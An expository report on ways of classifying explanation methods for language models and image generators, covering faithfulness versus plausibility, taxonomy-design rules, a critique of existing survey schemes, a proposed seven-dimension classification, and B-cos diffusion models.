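# Dimensions for classifying explanations of text and image generators

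## Text and image generators and what it means to explain them

In this report, a generator is a machine-learning model that produces text or images. The term covers language models, which run chatbots, and text-to-image models, which turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. People have practical reasons to ask why a generator produced a particular output. A reader may wonder whether to trust a date, or an illustrator who cannot get a prompt to work may want to know which word is at fault. Researchers have built many methods that they say can answer such questions. Schneider (2024) surveyed these methods in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* and listed the ways in which generators are harder to explain than earlier AI.

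This report uses two invented examples throughout. In the first, a user gives a chatbot two documents and asks about a bridge. Document A is a page on the bridge's history that includes the year it opened, and document B is a visitor guide with ticket prices and opening hours. The chatbot answers, "The bridge opened in 1932." In the second, a user asks an image generator for "a red car on a snowy road" and receives a picture of one.

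### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses all the tokens so far, including the prompt and any documents, to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The bridge opened in", it might assign 0.90 to "1932", 0.04 to "1931" and split the rest among thousands of other tokens. (Many models split a year into several tokens, but this example uses one for simplicity.) The program then picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end.

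Written out, the probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. An operator can also turn the randomness off and always take the most likely token.

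Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is attention. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and attention moves information between these vectors. It computes a query, a key and a value from each one. The query at one position, multiplied with the keys at all the others, gives a score for each pairing. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position then receives the average of the values under those weights. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, give the standard formula, in which d is the length of a key vector:

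Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A transformer runs many of these operations side by side, in units called heads, and stacks them in layers. In a model that writes from left to right, a mask blocks attention to later tokens. When the chatbot computes the token after "opened in", some heads may put heavy weight on the year in document A. Researchers dispute how much that weight explains the chatbot's output.

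Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights. According to Schneider, developers first train the network to predict tokens on a huge body of text, then usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions carried out well, and often on human judgements of its answers too. The chatbot can therefore produce the year 1932 in its answer either by copying it from document A or by reproducing something that training left in the weights.

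### How a diffusion model draws

Most text-to-image models use diffusion. In training, a program takes a real picture x₀ and adds a little random noise, over and over, until only noise remains. Each step has the form

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

where ε is fresh random noise and βₜ sets how much of it goes in. A network learns to undo the damage. To make a new picture, the process starts from pure noise and runs the other way: the network estimates the noise present, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats. This is denoising. Li and colleagues ran two current models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with 28 denoising steps for each picture.

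Image generators of this kind usually denoise a compressed version of the picture. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that has three parts. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) encodes the prompt as vectors. A diffusion transformer then denoises the compressed version, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Compression shrinks each side 16-fold, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells.

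Without a prompt, a diffusion model produces some picture resembling its training data, so the prompt has to steer every step to make the car red. Earlier models did this through cross-attention, in which queries come from positions in the unfinished picture, while keys and values come from the prompt's tokens. A patch in the middle of the canvas can thus draw heavily on "red" and "car" while a patch near the bottom draws on "snowy". Newer diffusion transformers use joint attention, which pools text and image tokens. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the pooled keys as K = [Kₜ; Kᵥ], text keys followed by image keys, with the values joined in the same way, so that any token can attend to any other. This matters for tracing a word's effect, because the vectors for "red" and "car" now change as the picture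 takes shape, whereas in cross-attention the picture does not affect them.

### Other designs, and which ones lead

Some image generators, called autoregressive models, predict image tokens in sequence, much as a language model predicts words. These tokens come from a vocabulary of small units of visual code, which a separate network converts to and from pixels. Infinity-2B, the autoregressive model in the comparison by Li and colleagues, begins with a single token for the entire canvas and works through 13 scales from coarse to fine.

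*Omni-Diffusion-Distill* (2026) describes hybrid models that write text token by token but produce pictures by diffusion, and others that use diffusion for both. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) presents a language model that can write token by token or by diffusion; for text, the "noise" consists of blanked-out tokens that the model fills in. Knowing whether a generator produces text or pictures is therefore not enough to tell how it produces them, and a method that depends on next-token probabilities may work on one generator's pictures and be useless on another's.

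*Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) calls diffusion the dominant paradigm for text-to-image generation, and that looks right for published research. It is less clear for commercial models. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rates models by Elo score from head-to-head comparisons. Among models released up to September 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 lead with 1195 and 1189, and the best model with downloadable weights, Qwen-Image-2.1, is eighteenth at 1035. OpenAI (2025) described the image generation inside GPT-4o as autoregressive, in contrast to its earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model. But when Images 2.0 came out in April 2026, the company declined to say whether it used diffusion, token prediction or a mixture, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's image products generate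 4 billion pictures a week, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), and outsiders cannot be sure what mechanism an explanation of those pictures would have to describe.

### What there is to ask about one output

"Why did it produce this?" sounds like one question. For either example it breaks up into many.

| What the question is about | "The bridge opened in 1932." | The picture of the red car |
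|---|---|---|
| One detail | Why 1932 and not 1931? | Why is the car an old hatchback? |
| Manner | Why "opened" and not "dates from"? | Why a photograph and not a drawing? |
| Selection | Why the opening year, and nothing about the designer? | Why are there pine trees, and no other traffic? |
| Origin | Did the year come from document A or from training? | Does the car copy a particular photograph in the training data? |
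| Faults | If the year is wrong, what led to the error? | Why does the snow beside the car have a pink tint? |
| Habits | Does this chatbot generally follow documents over what training left in its weights? | Why do most of this generator's cars face left? |
| History | Would the answer differ without the user's earlier messages? | The user then asked for a bigger car. Why did the road change too? |

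An answer to one of these questions may not help with another. The word *red* in the prompt explains the colour of the car, but not the presence of pine trees, which the prompt didn't ask for. The dimensions researchers use to classify explanation methods are largely meant to capture such differences.

### Why a classifier is easier

Much of the older work on explanation dealt with classifiers, models that assign an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "car" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Researchers developed the standard explanation tools for these models. For instance, a heat map over a photograph shows how much each region contributed to the score for "car". Generators do not fit this setup, for several reasons.

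A classifier's label is a single decision, while a generated text or picture contains a great many. Schneider notes that a yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit, whereas generated artefacts run from thousands to millions. The heat map works because there is one number to divide among the regions. The bridge answer could also be reduced to one number, the logarithm of its total probability, but this is the sum of the logarithms for the separate tokens, so it mixes the year with everything else. Suppose a researcher deletes document A (removing something to see what changes is called an ablation) and the sentence becomes far less likely. The chatbot may have lost the year, or it may have become more likely to begin with "I could not find". In the second case, the probability drops at the word "The", and the drop has little to do with 1932. An explainer therefore has to choose which part of the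 output matters before measuring anything. This choice is even harder with diffusion models, which don't provide a list of probabilities for the hatchback, the trees and the empty road.

The same prompt can yield "1932" on one run and "1931" on another, or two quite different cars, because the random draw or the starting noise differs. The review *Explainable Generative AI* (2026) concludes from this that explanation should concern the whole family of outputs a generator could plausibly produce, and not "a causal account of a single realized instance". That seems to go too far. If the operator records the random numbers, the run is in principle repeatable, and the single output has causes that can be traced. The person who received the answer "1932" is also asking about that particular answer. The review does have a point, though, about what such an explanation can contain. If "1932" came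 up with a probability of 0.90, the prompt and the weights explain why it was that likely. If "1931" came up with a probability of 0.04, they explain only why it was possible, and the random draw determined that it was chosen.

Generators also build their outputs in steps, and each step feeds the next. Once the chatbot has produced "The bridge opened in", a date or a month is nearly forced, so part of the reason for "1932" lies in the chatbot's own earlier words. In the picture, a dark smudge that survives the early denoising steps may become the car, and every later step has to fit around it. Attention also shifts during generation. Li and colleagues tracked attention sinks, positions that receive far more attention than their content warrants. In FLUX.1, image tokens made up 41% of the strongest sinks early in the process and 50% towards the end. Attention weights from one denoising step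 therefore don't represent the whole run.

Some steps happen outside the model. Schneider describes chatbots in which a separate program searches the web and inserts the results into the prompt, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* mentions a prompt enhancer that rewrites requests the model tends to misread. If a user types "a red car on a snowy road", the generator may receive a paragraph about pine forests and winter light. The trees in the image are then easy to explain, as long as someone saved that paragraph.

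### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

Here, an explanation is anything offered as an answer to a "why" question about a generator, such as a sentence, a set of scores, a heat map, or a few training examples. An explanation method is a repeatable procedure that produces explanations. Neither definition requires the answer to be right, because that still has to be determined.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that are easily confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They call this the model's "reasoning process", but that phrase is awkward for a program that removes noise from a grid, so it is safer to speak of what caused the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations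 with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and notes that plausibility is usually measured by comparing the words a method highlights with those that human annotators highlighted, or by asking people directly. Neither check involves the inner workings of the model. Schneider treats "understandability" as a synonym for plausibility, which is slightly imprecise because a person can understand an explanation without believing it.

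Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the two with the example of a second model that is trained on explanations written by people and then writes explanations of the first model's decisions. Its training rewards text that sounds like a human explanation, but nothing ties that text to the first model's computation. If such a model were attached to the chatbot, it might output, "The answer is 1932 because the history page gives that year." The sentence is fluent, and document A does give that year. But suppose a researcher changes the year in document A to 1923 and runs the chatbot again. If "1932" is still by far the most likely token, the year came mainly from the chatbot's training, and the explanation named the wrong cause. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its conclusion another way.

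If the edit lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.90 to 0.60, document A was only part of the reason for that answer, and an explanation that credits it alone is partly right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. It cites a crude check of this kind from Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who scramble the model's weights and run the explanation method again. A heat map that still links "red" to the car after the scrambling cannot be describing what the model learned, even though it might look convincing because the car is visibly red.

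Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They warn that when legal consequences depend on an explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, since an implausible one would at least prompt somebody to check.

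## Rules for a taxonomy and the schemes proposed so far

Surveys group explanation methods under headings such as "feature attribution" or "post hoc". Readers often consult these surveys to judge how far to trust a heat map or a sentence of explanation, and what they can learn from a heading depends on how the surveyors chose their headings. Researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, have developed rules for choosing such headings, and the rules also apply to explanation methods.

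### What makes a taxonomy

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two values, such that every object has exactly one value on every dimension. In symbols, a taxonomy T with n dimensions is

T = {Dᵢ, i = 1, …, n | Dᵢ = {Cᵢⱼ, j = 1, …, kᵢ; kᵢ ≥ 2}}

where Dᵢ is a dimension, kᵢ is the number of values it has, and Cᵢⱼ is one of those values. (They use the word "characteristic" for a value.) "Exactly one" combines two requirements. The values must be mutually exclusive, so that no object has two of them, and jointly exhaustive, so that no object has none.

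Suppose a taxonomy sorts explanation methods by what they explain, with the values "language model" and "image generator". A method that deletes one word of the prompt and compares the outputs works on both, so the values are not exclusive. A method for music generators fits neither, so the values are not exhaustive. Adding the value "both" makes them exclusive, and restricting the taxonomy to text and image generators makes them exhaustive.

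A scheme can meet this definition and still be useless, such as one that sorts methods by whether their names have an odd or even number of letters. Nickerson and colleagues therefore list five qualities of a useful taxonomy. It is concise, with few enough dimensions and values for a person to keep in mind. It is robust, which they use to mean that it has enough dimensions and values to tell the objects apart. It is comprehensive, with a place for every known object or, on a second reading they also allow, every dimension that matters. It is extendible, so people can add dimensions or values when new kinds of object appear. It is also explanatory, because an object's position helps people understand the object without describing it in full detail.

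They acknowledge that conciseness and robustness conflict, and they set no limits for either. Most of the taxonomies in the 73 papers they surveyed had four dimensions or fewer, and a few had more than ten. They regard the five marks as necessary but not sufficient. The only sufficient condition they can offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular.

Parsons and Wand (2008) had proposed a stricter test, that placing an object in a class should let people infer properties of it that they have not observed. Nickerson and colleagues decline to make this a general requirement because many useful taxonomies fail it, including, they contend, the Linnaean classification of living things. That example is strange, since a zoologist who knows that an animal is a bird can confidently infer that its heart has four chambers. For explanation methods, people would most like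 to infer faithfulness, but a scheme can satisfy Nickerson and colleagues' rules without establishing whether the methods in one class are more faithful than those in another.

They advise a designer to settle on a meta-characteristic before choosing dimensions. This is an overarching property from which all the others follow, and it depends on the taxonomy's purpose and who will use it. In their example, a taxonomy of computers, the relevant properties include memory and processor speed for buyers who care about processing power, and the user interface and how many applications can run at once for buyers who care about what they can do with the machine. Without a meta-characteristic, a researcher may collect many features and hope that a pattern emerges. They concede that the meta-characteristic sometimes becomes clear only partway through the work.

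The rest of the method consists of repeated rounds. In each round, the designer either groups actual objects by what they have in common or starts from concepts and checks them against objects, then revises the dimensions. The rounds end when the scheme meets the formal definition, the five marks and any other conditions the designer has set.

Many researchers adopted the method, but often only in part. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2022), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, collected 164 articles about taxonomies in information systems. Of the 160 that built one, 123 used the 2013 method, but only 85 gave a clear meta-characteristic, 76 (48%) made clear whether their values were mutually exclusive, and 59 (37%) made clear whether they were exhaustive. The taxonomies that didn't report these properties may well follow the rules, but a reader would have to sort the objects again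 to find out. Kundisch and colleagues also slightly relax the rule that values must be exclusive and exhaustive, allowing exceptions that the designer should justify for each dimension.

### One method under several headings

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examines eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that present or discuss taxonomies of explanation methods. Speith chose papers he considered representative and did not attempt a systematic review. The papers predate today's chatbots, and their examples mostly concern classifiers, but the faults he found recur in schemes for generators.

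He identified four approaches. A functioning-based taxonomy sorts methods by how they get information out of a model, for instance by altering the input slightly or by reading gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. A result-based taxonomy sorts them by whether they produce importance scores, examples, or a surrogate, which is a simpler model that imitates the original. A conceptual taxonomy uses several separate dimensions, usually stage (whether the model is understandable by design or a method explains it after training), scope (whether the explanation covers one prediction or the whole model) and applicability (whether the method works on any model or only certain kinds). A mixed taxonomy combines elements of the other three.

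The mixed taxonomies have the most serious fault, because they present overlapping groups as separate ones. They start with stage and applicability and then divide the methods into four groups: explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. These groups overlap because "visual" describes the form of an explanation, while "local" describes how much it covers. For example, a heat map showing which regions of one photograph led to the label "car" is visual, local and about feature relevance.

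Conceptual taxonomies do better, though they can also violate the formal definition. Speith notes that the applicability dimension covers only methods that explain a model after training, so a model that is understandable by design has no value on it.

Three well-known examples show how differently surveys can classify the same method. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to one input, records the outputs and fits a simple surrogate model to them. The surrogate's weights show which parts of the input mattered. Integrated gradients scores each part of the input by adding up gradients in small steps from a blank input to the real one. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) uses examples of a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, to find a matching direction in the model's internal activations, then measures how much that concept matters for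 a class such as "zebra". Speith compared how Angelov and colleagues (2021), Belle and Papantonis (2021), McDermid and colleagues (2021) and Samek and Müller (2019) classified these three methods. A dash means he lists no classification.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Explanation by simplification | Feature importance, from perturbation | Explaining with surrogates |
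| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, from gradients | Explaining with local perturbations |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. "Explanation by simplification" and "surrogate" are two names for one category, and Speith objects to the first because it suggests that the original model was simplified. LIME builds a surrogate to obtain importance scores, so both labels fit. Integrated gradients computes gradients at a series of altered inputs, which may be why Samek and Müller classify it as a perturbation method. The two surveys disagree in the opposite direction about DeepLIFT, a related method. McDermid and colleagues call it perturbation-based, while Samek and Müller say it uses the model's structure. The label "meta-explanation" for TCAV is harder to defend, because the label refers to methods that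 combine explanations produced by other methods, whereas TCAV works directly on the model's activations.

Speith proposes keeping the conceptual dimensions, adding functioning, result and output format as separate dimensions, and letting a method have several values on many of them. On the result dimension, LIME then counts as both a surrogate and a feature-relevance method. Separating the dimensions solves the problem of the four boxes. Allowing several values gives up exclusivity, but a designer can always restore it by replacing a dimension that has three overlapping values with three yes-or-no dimensions, such as "Does the method build a surrogate?" Every method then has exactly one value on each of these dimensions, so the scheme satisfies the 2013 definition again, although it is longer.

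However, allowing a method several values can also hide a confusion between dimensions. "Visual" and "local" overlap because they answer different questions, so they belong in separate dimensions. A designer who allows several values should first check that they all answer the same question.

Sokol and Flach, in one of the papers Speith reviewed, list more than 30 dimensions, which Speith thinks is too many to give readers an overview. He suggests putting such detail in a searchable database and giving newcomers a decision tree. The tree would resemble a taxonomy by Arya and colleagues, in which developers answer a series of questions about their needs to find a suitable method.

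### Schneider's scheme for generators

Schneider designed his scheme for generators. He followed the procedure of Nickerson and colleagues, alternating between concepts, mostly from earlier surveys, and research papers. He searched Google Scholar from 15 February to 15 March 2024 for phrases such as "explainability large language models" and "explainability diffusion model", then followed citations backwards and forwards. He preferred peer-reviewed work but also included preprints after assessing their quality. His account of the process does not include a meta-characteristic, the number of rounds or the ending conditions, all of which Kundisch and colleagues looked for in their audit.

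The scheme divides into properties of the explanation and properties of the method that produces it.

| Group | Dimension | Values |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Input scope | One input (local), or the model's behaviour in general (global) |
| | Output scope | One attribute of the output, or all of them |
| | Interaction scope | One input and its output, or the entire interaction |
| | Modality | One medium, or several |
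| | Interactivity | The user can ask for more, or cannot |
| | Content | Static (the same kind of content for every output), or dynamic (content that varies with the output) |
| The method | Foundational source | Model, optimisation (the training process), training data, prompt |
| | Required access | Black box, or white box |
| | Explainer | The model itself, or another model or algorithm |
| | Sample difficulty | Simple samples, or difficult ones |

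The last entry in Schneider's table covers dimensions that older surveys had established, which he mentions but mostly doesn't develop. He does explain one of them, input scope, in the text alongside the new kinds of scope.

Output scope is the most useful addition, because it separates an explanation of the year 1932 from an explanation of the whole sentence. The distinction between static and dynamic content is also new to most readers. A heat map of the red car has static content, since it scores every part of the canvas, as it would for any picture. The content of a written explanation is dynamic and might cover the car's colour in one case and the winter light in another.

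Interaction scope covers questions such as why the road changed when the user asked for a bigger car. Schneider found no existing technique that explicitly explains an entire interaction, so this value is empty. Kundisch and colleagues accept empty values if the designer derived them from concepts and says that they are empty, as Schneider does.

Schneider's new dimensions do not include timing or audience, although he describes attribution methods as typically "post hoc" and counts the variety of users among the reasons why generators are hard to explain. The survey is also inconsistent about what "scope" traditionally meant. According to the text, it referred to inputs, meaning one sample or all of them, but according to two figure captions it referred only to outputs. The text is right, as it matches the usage in Speith's review, where "local" means a single prediction and "global" the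 whole model.

Several of the dimensions don't fully meet the 2013 definition. For example, black-box and white-box access are not exhaustive, and Schneider himself mentions a wide range of "grey-box" access between them. A researcher who measures how an edit to document A changes the probability of "1932" needs access to the model's output probabilities, but not its weights.

Sample difficulty is a property of the input being explained. Saha and colleagues (2022), cited by Schneider, found that GPT-3's explanations got worse much faster than human ones as examples became harder. But LIME runs the same computation on easy and hard inputs, so it has no fixed position on this dimension. Difficulty is better treated as a condition to vary when testing a method.

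A deeper problem with "foundational source" is that it combines two ideas. Schneider introduces the sources as things that people can modify to make a model more explainable. For example, they can add more and better explanations to the training data, since a model trained on text without the word "because" would never write it. But a user who asks whether the year 1932 came from training wants to know the origin of that answer. Improving the training data so that a chatbot explains itself better and searching that data for the origin of a fact are different activities that rely on different evidence, so readers learn little about either from a heading that covers both.

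Schneider also criticises the headings that surveys normally use. He points out that "feature attribution" describes what an explanation looks like, whereas "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to reverse-engineer a network, describes what researchers study and how. He still uses both headings when he reviews the methods, because readers already know them. This is reasonable for a survey, but it means that his new dimensions play only a small part in organising it.

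### Architecture, and a return to timing and audience

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods for language models by the type of transformer they explain. Encoder-only models such as BERT process text in both directions and are used mainly to analyse it. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 generate text from left to right. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 have one part that processes the input and another that generates the output, joined by cross-attention. Palikhe and colleagues argue that these designs process information differently and so raise different problems of explanation.

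Architecture limits which methods will run on a model. For example, a method that traces cross-attention between encoder and decoder can't be used on GPT-4. But architecture reveals much less about what an explanation claims. Feature attribution appears under all three of the scheme's headings, and LIME could appear under any of them because it needs only inputs and outputs. Diffusion models would also need a separate set of headings.

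Their summary table also records scope and when the explanation is produced. Of its 24 entries, 20 are post hoc and four are "prompt time", meaning that the method has the model write out its reasoning or its own explanation. Scope has only two values, local and global, but they overlap in one entry, edge probing, which tests what a model's internal vectors encode about grammar and meaning.

The 2026 review *Explainable Generative AI* includes both timing and audience, and it documents its selection of papers far more fully than the other surveys. In April 2025 the reviewers searched six databases for peer-reviewed papers published since 2020 that mentioned both explainable AI and generative AI. They found 261 records, removed 114 duplicates, added three papers found through the others, and excluded 86 of the resulting 150. That should leave 64, but the review covers 63 (18 review articles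 and 45 primary studies). The reviewers looked for common themes in the review articles, then used those themes to classify the techniques in the primary studies.

One of their classifications sorts techniques by novelty into existing, modified and new. Another uses five dimensions: mechanism, timing, scope, audience and methodological nature. Mechanisms include feature attribution and interpreting a model's latent space, its internal system of representations. Timing is either ante hoc, when the explanation is part of the model's design, or post hoc. Scope is local, global or mixed. Audiences include developers, end users, policymakers and educators. The reviewers found that most techniques are post hoc and explain individual outputs, and that developers and end users receive much more attention than policymakers or educators.

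Methodological nature is the weakest of the five dimensions. The reviewers define quantitative techniques as those that use numbers or visual outputs, and qualitative ones as those that rely on text or expert interpretation. A heat map is then quantitative and a sentence qualitative, so the dimension is a coarse version of form. It also fails to separate the studies, since 66.7% are mixed, 17.8% purely quantitative and 15.6% purely qualitative.

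A larger problem is that the scheme doesn't record in enough detail what a technique explains. The examples of feature attribution include LIME applied to a language model that detects online harassment, and Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, applied to a system that distinguishes generated images from real ones. Both explain a classifier's verdict rather than why a generator wrote or drew something. Only four of the 45 studies involve diffusion models, so the totals provide little information about text-to-image generation.

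The search terms probably contributed to this. The search would not have found a paper that traces part of a picture to a word in the prompt but never uses the phrase "generative AI". The reviewers acknowledge that they may have missed recent preprints and related work under other names. Their percentages are shares of the papers that carry both labels, not of all research on explaining generators.

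The review does connect a method's position with its quality, describing ante hoc techniques as more closely aligned with the internal process of generation than post hoc ones. That may be true, but the review's evidence can't settle it. Thirteen of the studies include techniques that nobody evaluated, and many of the metrics in the others measure how well the model performs rather than whether the explanation is faithful. The reviewers also propose a "GenAI Explainability Triangle" of transparent mechanisms, interpretability for users and faithful evaluation. A single method can pursue all three goals, so the triangle can be used to judge methods but not to classify them.

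### Seven dimensions

This classification is for someone who has an explanation of a text or picture and wants to know how to interpret it. Its meta-characteristic is what that person needs to know about a method to identify the claims in its explanations and how they could be checked. Seven dimensions follow from this.

| Dimension | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the explanation arises | Built into the model, produced during generation, computed afterwards |
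| Target | What it explains | One feature of an output, a whole output, the model's general behaviour, a whole conversation |
| Source | Where it looks for reasons | The prompt and supplied documents, the training data, the model's internal computation |
| Explainer | Who or what makes it | The generator itself, or an outside method |
| Access | What the explainer must be able to see | Text only (for pictures, the prompt and the finished image), output probabilities, or weights and activations, with or without the training data |
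| Audience | Who or what uses it | For example users, developers, auditors or another program |
| Form | How it reaches the audience | Scores, heat map, examples, text, dialogue |

Target and source determine what an explanation claims. The explanation "The year came from document A" has one feature of the output, the year, as its target and a supplied document as its source. A researcher can test it by editing the document. Timing and explainer affect how closely the explanation is tied to the process that produced the output. For example, a reason that a chatbot writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Access determines who can make or repeat the explanation. Audience and form matter mainly for plausibility. For example, an illustrator may not understand a table of scores that satisfies a developer.

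Most of the seven dimensions have precedents. Source, explainer and access come from Schneider, though source here means only where one looks for an explanation's reasons. Target combines his three kinds of scope, and form includes modality and interactivity. Timing and audience appear in *Explainable Generative AI*. This report omits architecture because it mostly affects whether a particular method will run, and novelty because it changes over time.

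Omitting mechanism is more debatable, since most surveys put it first. But they disagreed about how to classify LIME and integrated gradients by mechanism. Access separates the two methods without requiring a decision about what counts as perturbation, because LIME needs only the model's outputs, while integrated gradients needs the weights.

Faithfulness is not a dimension either, although Speith suggests it as one. He argues that methods that use a model's internals tend to be more faithful than those that don't. Schneider, however, cites studies that found some gradient-based methods unreliable, even though they use the internals. Researchers also have to measure faithfulness, and the same method may be faithful on one generator and not on another. If the scheme assigned faithfulness in advance, researchers could not use the scheme to test whether timing or access predicts it.

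Seven dimensions are more than most published taxonomies have, and three of them break the rule of exclusivity. Source allows several values because an output can have several origins. For example, the year can come partly from document A and partly from training. Form allows several because a heat map can come with a caption, and audience allows several because a user and a developer can read the same heat map. Each use of a method should have exactly one value for each of the other four dimensions: timing, target, explainer and access. A method that can explain either a single word or a whole answer gets a separate entry for each use.

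## Timing of the explanation

An explanation is built in when developers designed or trained the generator so that its computation must divide into parts people can interpret, and the explanation reports those parts. It arises during generation when a generator without this constraint, or a program monitoring one, produces it before the output is finished. The usual example is chain-of-thought, where a chatbot writes out steps before its answer. All other explanations come after generation.

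A method's timing is built in if the constraint is present and the explanation reports the resulting parts, even if somebody extracts the explanation much later. Otherwise, the timing depends on whether the explanation existed before the output was complete.

### Terms that overlap with "built in"

The papers that Speith reviewed separate ante hoc from post hoc explanations at the end of training, so chain-of-thought from a trained model counts as post hoc, although it comes before the answer. Palikhe and colleagues instead label chain-of-thought "prompt time", but they class attention-guided decoding as post hoc, even though the model generates its text during decoding.

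| Term | What authors usually mean | How it differs from "built in" |
|---|---|---|
| Ante hoc | Developers trained the model to be explainable | Nearly the same, but its opposite, post hoc, merges "during" and "after" |
| Intrinsic, inherent | The explanation is part of the model's computation | Often implies that the explanation is faithful, which needs a test |
| Transparent | People can see into the model, or can understand it | Anyone can inspect a network with published weights, yet nobody may understand it |
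| Model-specific | The method works only on some kinds of model | Integrated gradients needs a network with gradients, but researchers run it after generation |

Speith objects to "transparent" for the reason in the table. In the terms used here, published weights are a matter of access.

### When the evidence and the explanation date from different times

Suppose a program saves how much attention each patch of the canvas gives to the word "red" at every denoising step. A week later, a researcher averages these weights over heads, layers and steps and draws a heat map. The timing of this explanation is after generation, although the program recorded the weights during generation, because the researcher chose what to average afterward and could have drawn a different map from the same file. If the program had drawn the map while it was generating the image, the timing would be during generation.

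The time at which the evidence was recorded still matters, especially for pictures. In a left-to-right language model, earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so a researcher can run the finished bridge answer through the same weights and recover the same attention values, apart from rounding, even if nobody saved them. A finished picture doesn't contain the noisy intermediate images that preceded it. Without the original random numbers and settings, the researcher can only generate another red car, and its attention map would be evidence about the new picture rather than the original.

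### Diffusion models made of B-cos modules

An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and then adds a constant, called a bias. No input accounts for the bias, so contributions from the inputs alone don't add up to the output. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*, replaced these units in a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used B-cos units, which Böhle and colleagues had introduced in 2022:

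f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

Here x is the input vector, ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, cos(x, w) measures how closely the two vectors point the same way, and B is a setting above 1. If B = 2 and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) points the same way as the weights, so the output is 5, to which the first number contributes 1.8 and the second 3.2. The input (5, 0) is equally long but points in a different direction, so the B-cos unit outputs 1.8, while a unit without the cosine factor would output 3. A unit can thus produce a strong output only when its weights resemble its input, which makes the weights easier to interpret.

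For any one input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so each layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is W(x)x. The contribution of "red" to each pixel is the part of W(x)x that comes from the vector for "red", and the contributions of all the tokens sum to the output. Because W depends on x, deleting "red" would change the matrix as well as the input, so the resulting change in the output would not equal the word's contribution.

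Diffusion disrupts this arithmetic, and Bernold and colleagues made changes to reduce the disruption. They chose a sampling procedure that adds no fresh noise after the start, because such noise acts as a bias. The usual text encoder mixes information between tokens, so they used each token's vector from before the mixing. They gave every pixel six channels (its red, green and blue values, and one minus each value) so that dark colours also produce a strong signal. They removed the compression stage and generated pictures directly at 64 by 64 pixels. Some biases remain because the network also receives the unfinished picture and the step number.

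They trained the model for a million steps on 100,000 captioned images, 20,000 for each of five subjects: banana, cat, goat, flamingo and penguin. Training took about three days on one consumer graphics card. To check how much the biases matter, they rebuilt a picture of "a penguin with green hat" from W(x)x alone. The result was too dark, but after they rescaled each colour channel and its complement to sum to one, it matched the original with a mean squared error of 0.0045. The match is good, but it comes from a single picture made in 4 denoising steps, whereas the samples they used to judge image quality took 25.

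Bernold and colleagues also computed a relevance score for each token by summing its contributions over all pixels and channels, taking the absolute value and dividing by the total for all tokens. Over the training captions, "flamingo" averages 27.8%, "red" 9.3% and "a" 3.0%. The high scores of meaningful words are mainly evidence of plausibility, since people expect them, though Bernold and colleagues take them as support for faithfulness. Their better evidence for faithfulness comes from changing prompts while keeping the starting noise. Replacing "flamingo" with "pizza" changed the picture completely, while replacing "small" with "big" changed only some colours. When the model failed to draw a shark, the word "shark" scored 0.18%.

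The six channels also create a weakness in the score. A token that makes a pixel redder raises the red channel and lowers its complement by the same amount, so the two contributions cancel in the sum. The scores therefore add up to nearly the same total for every picture, and a word could determine the car's colour and still score low. The contributions to individual pixels and channels don't have this problem.

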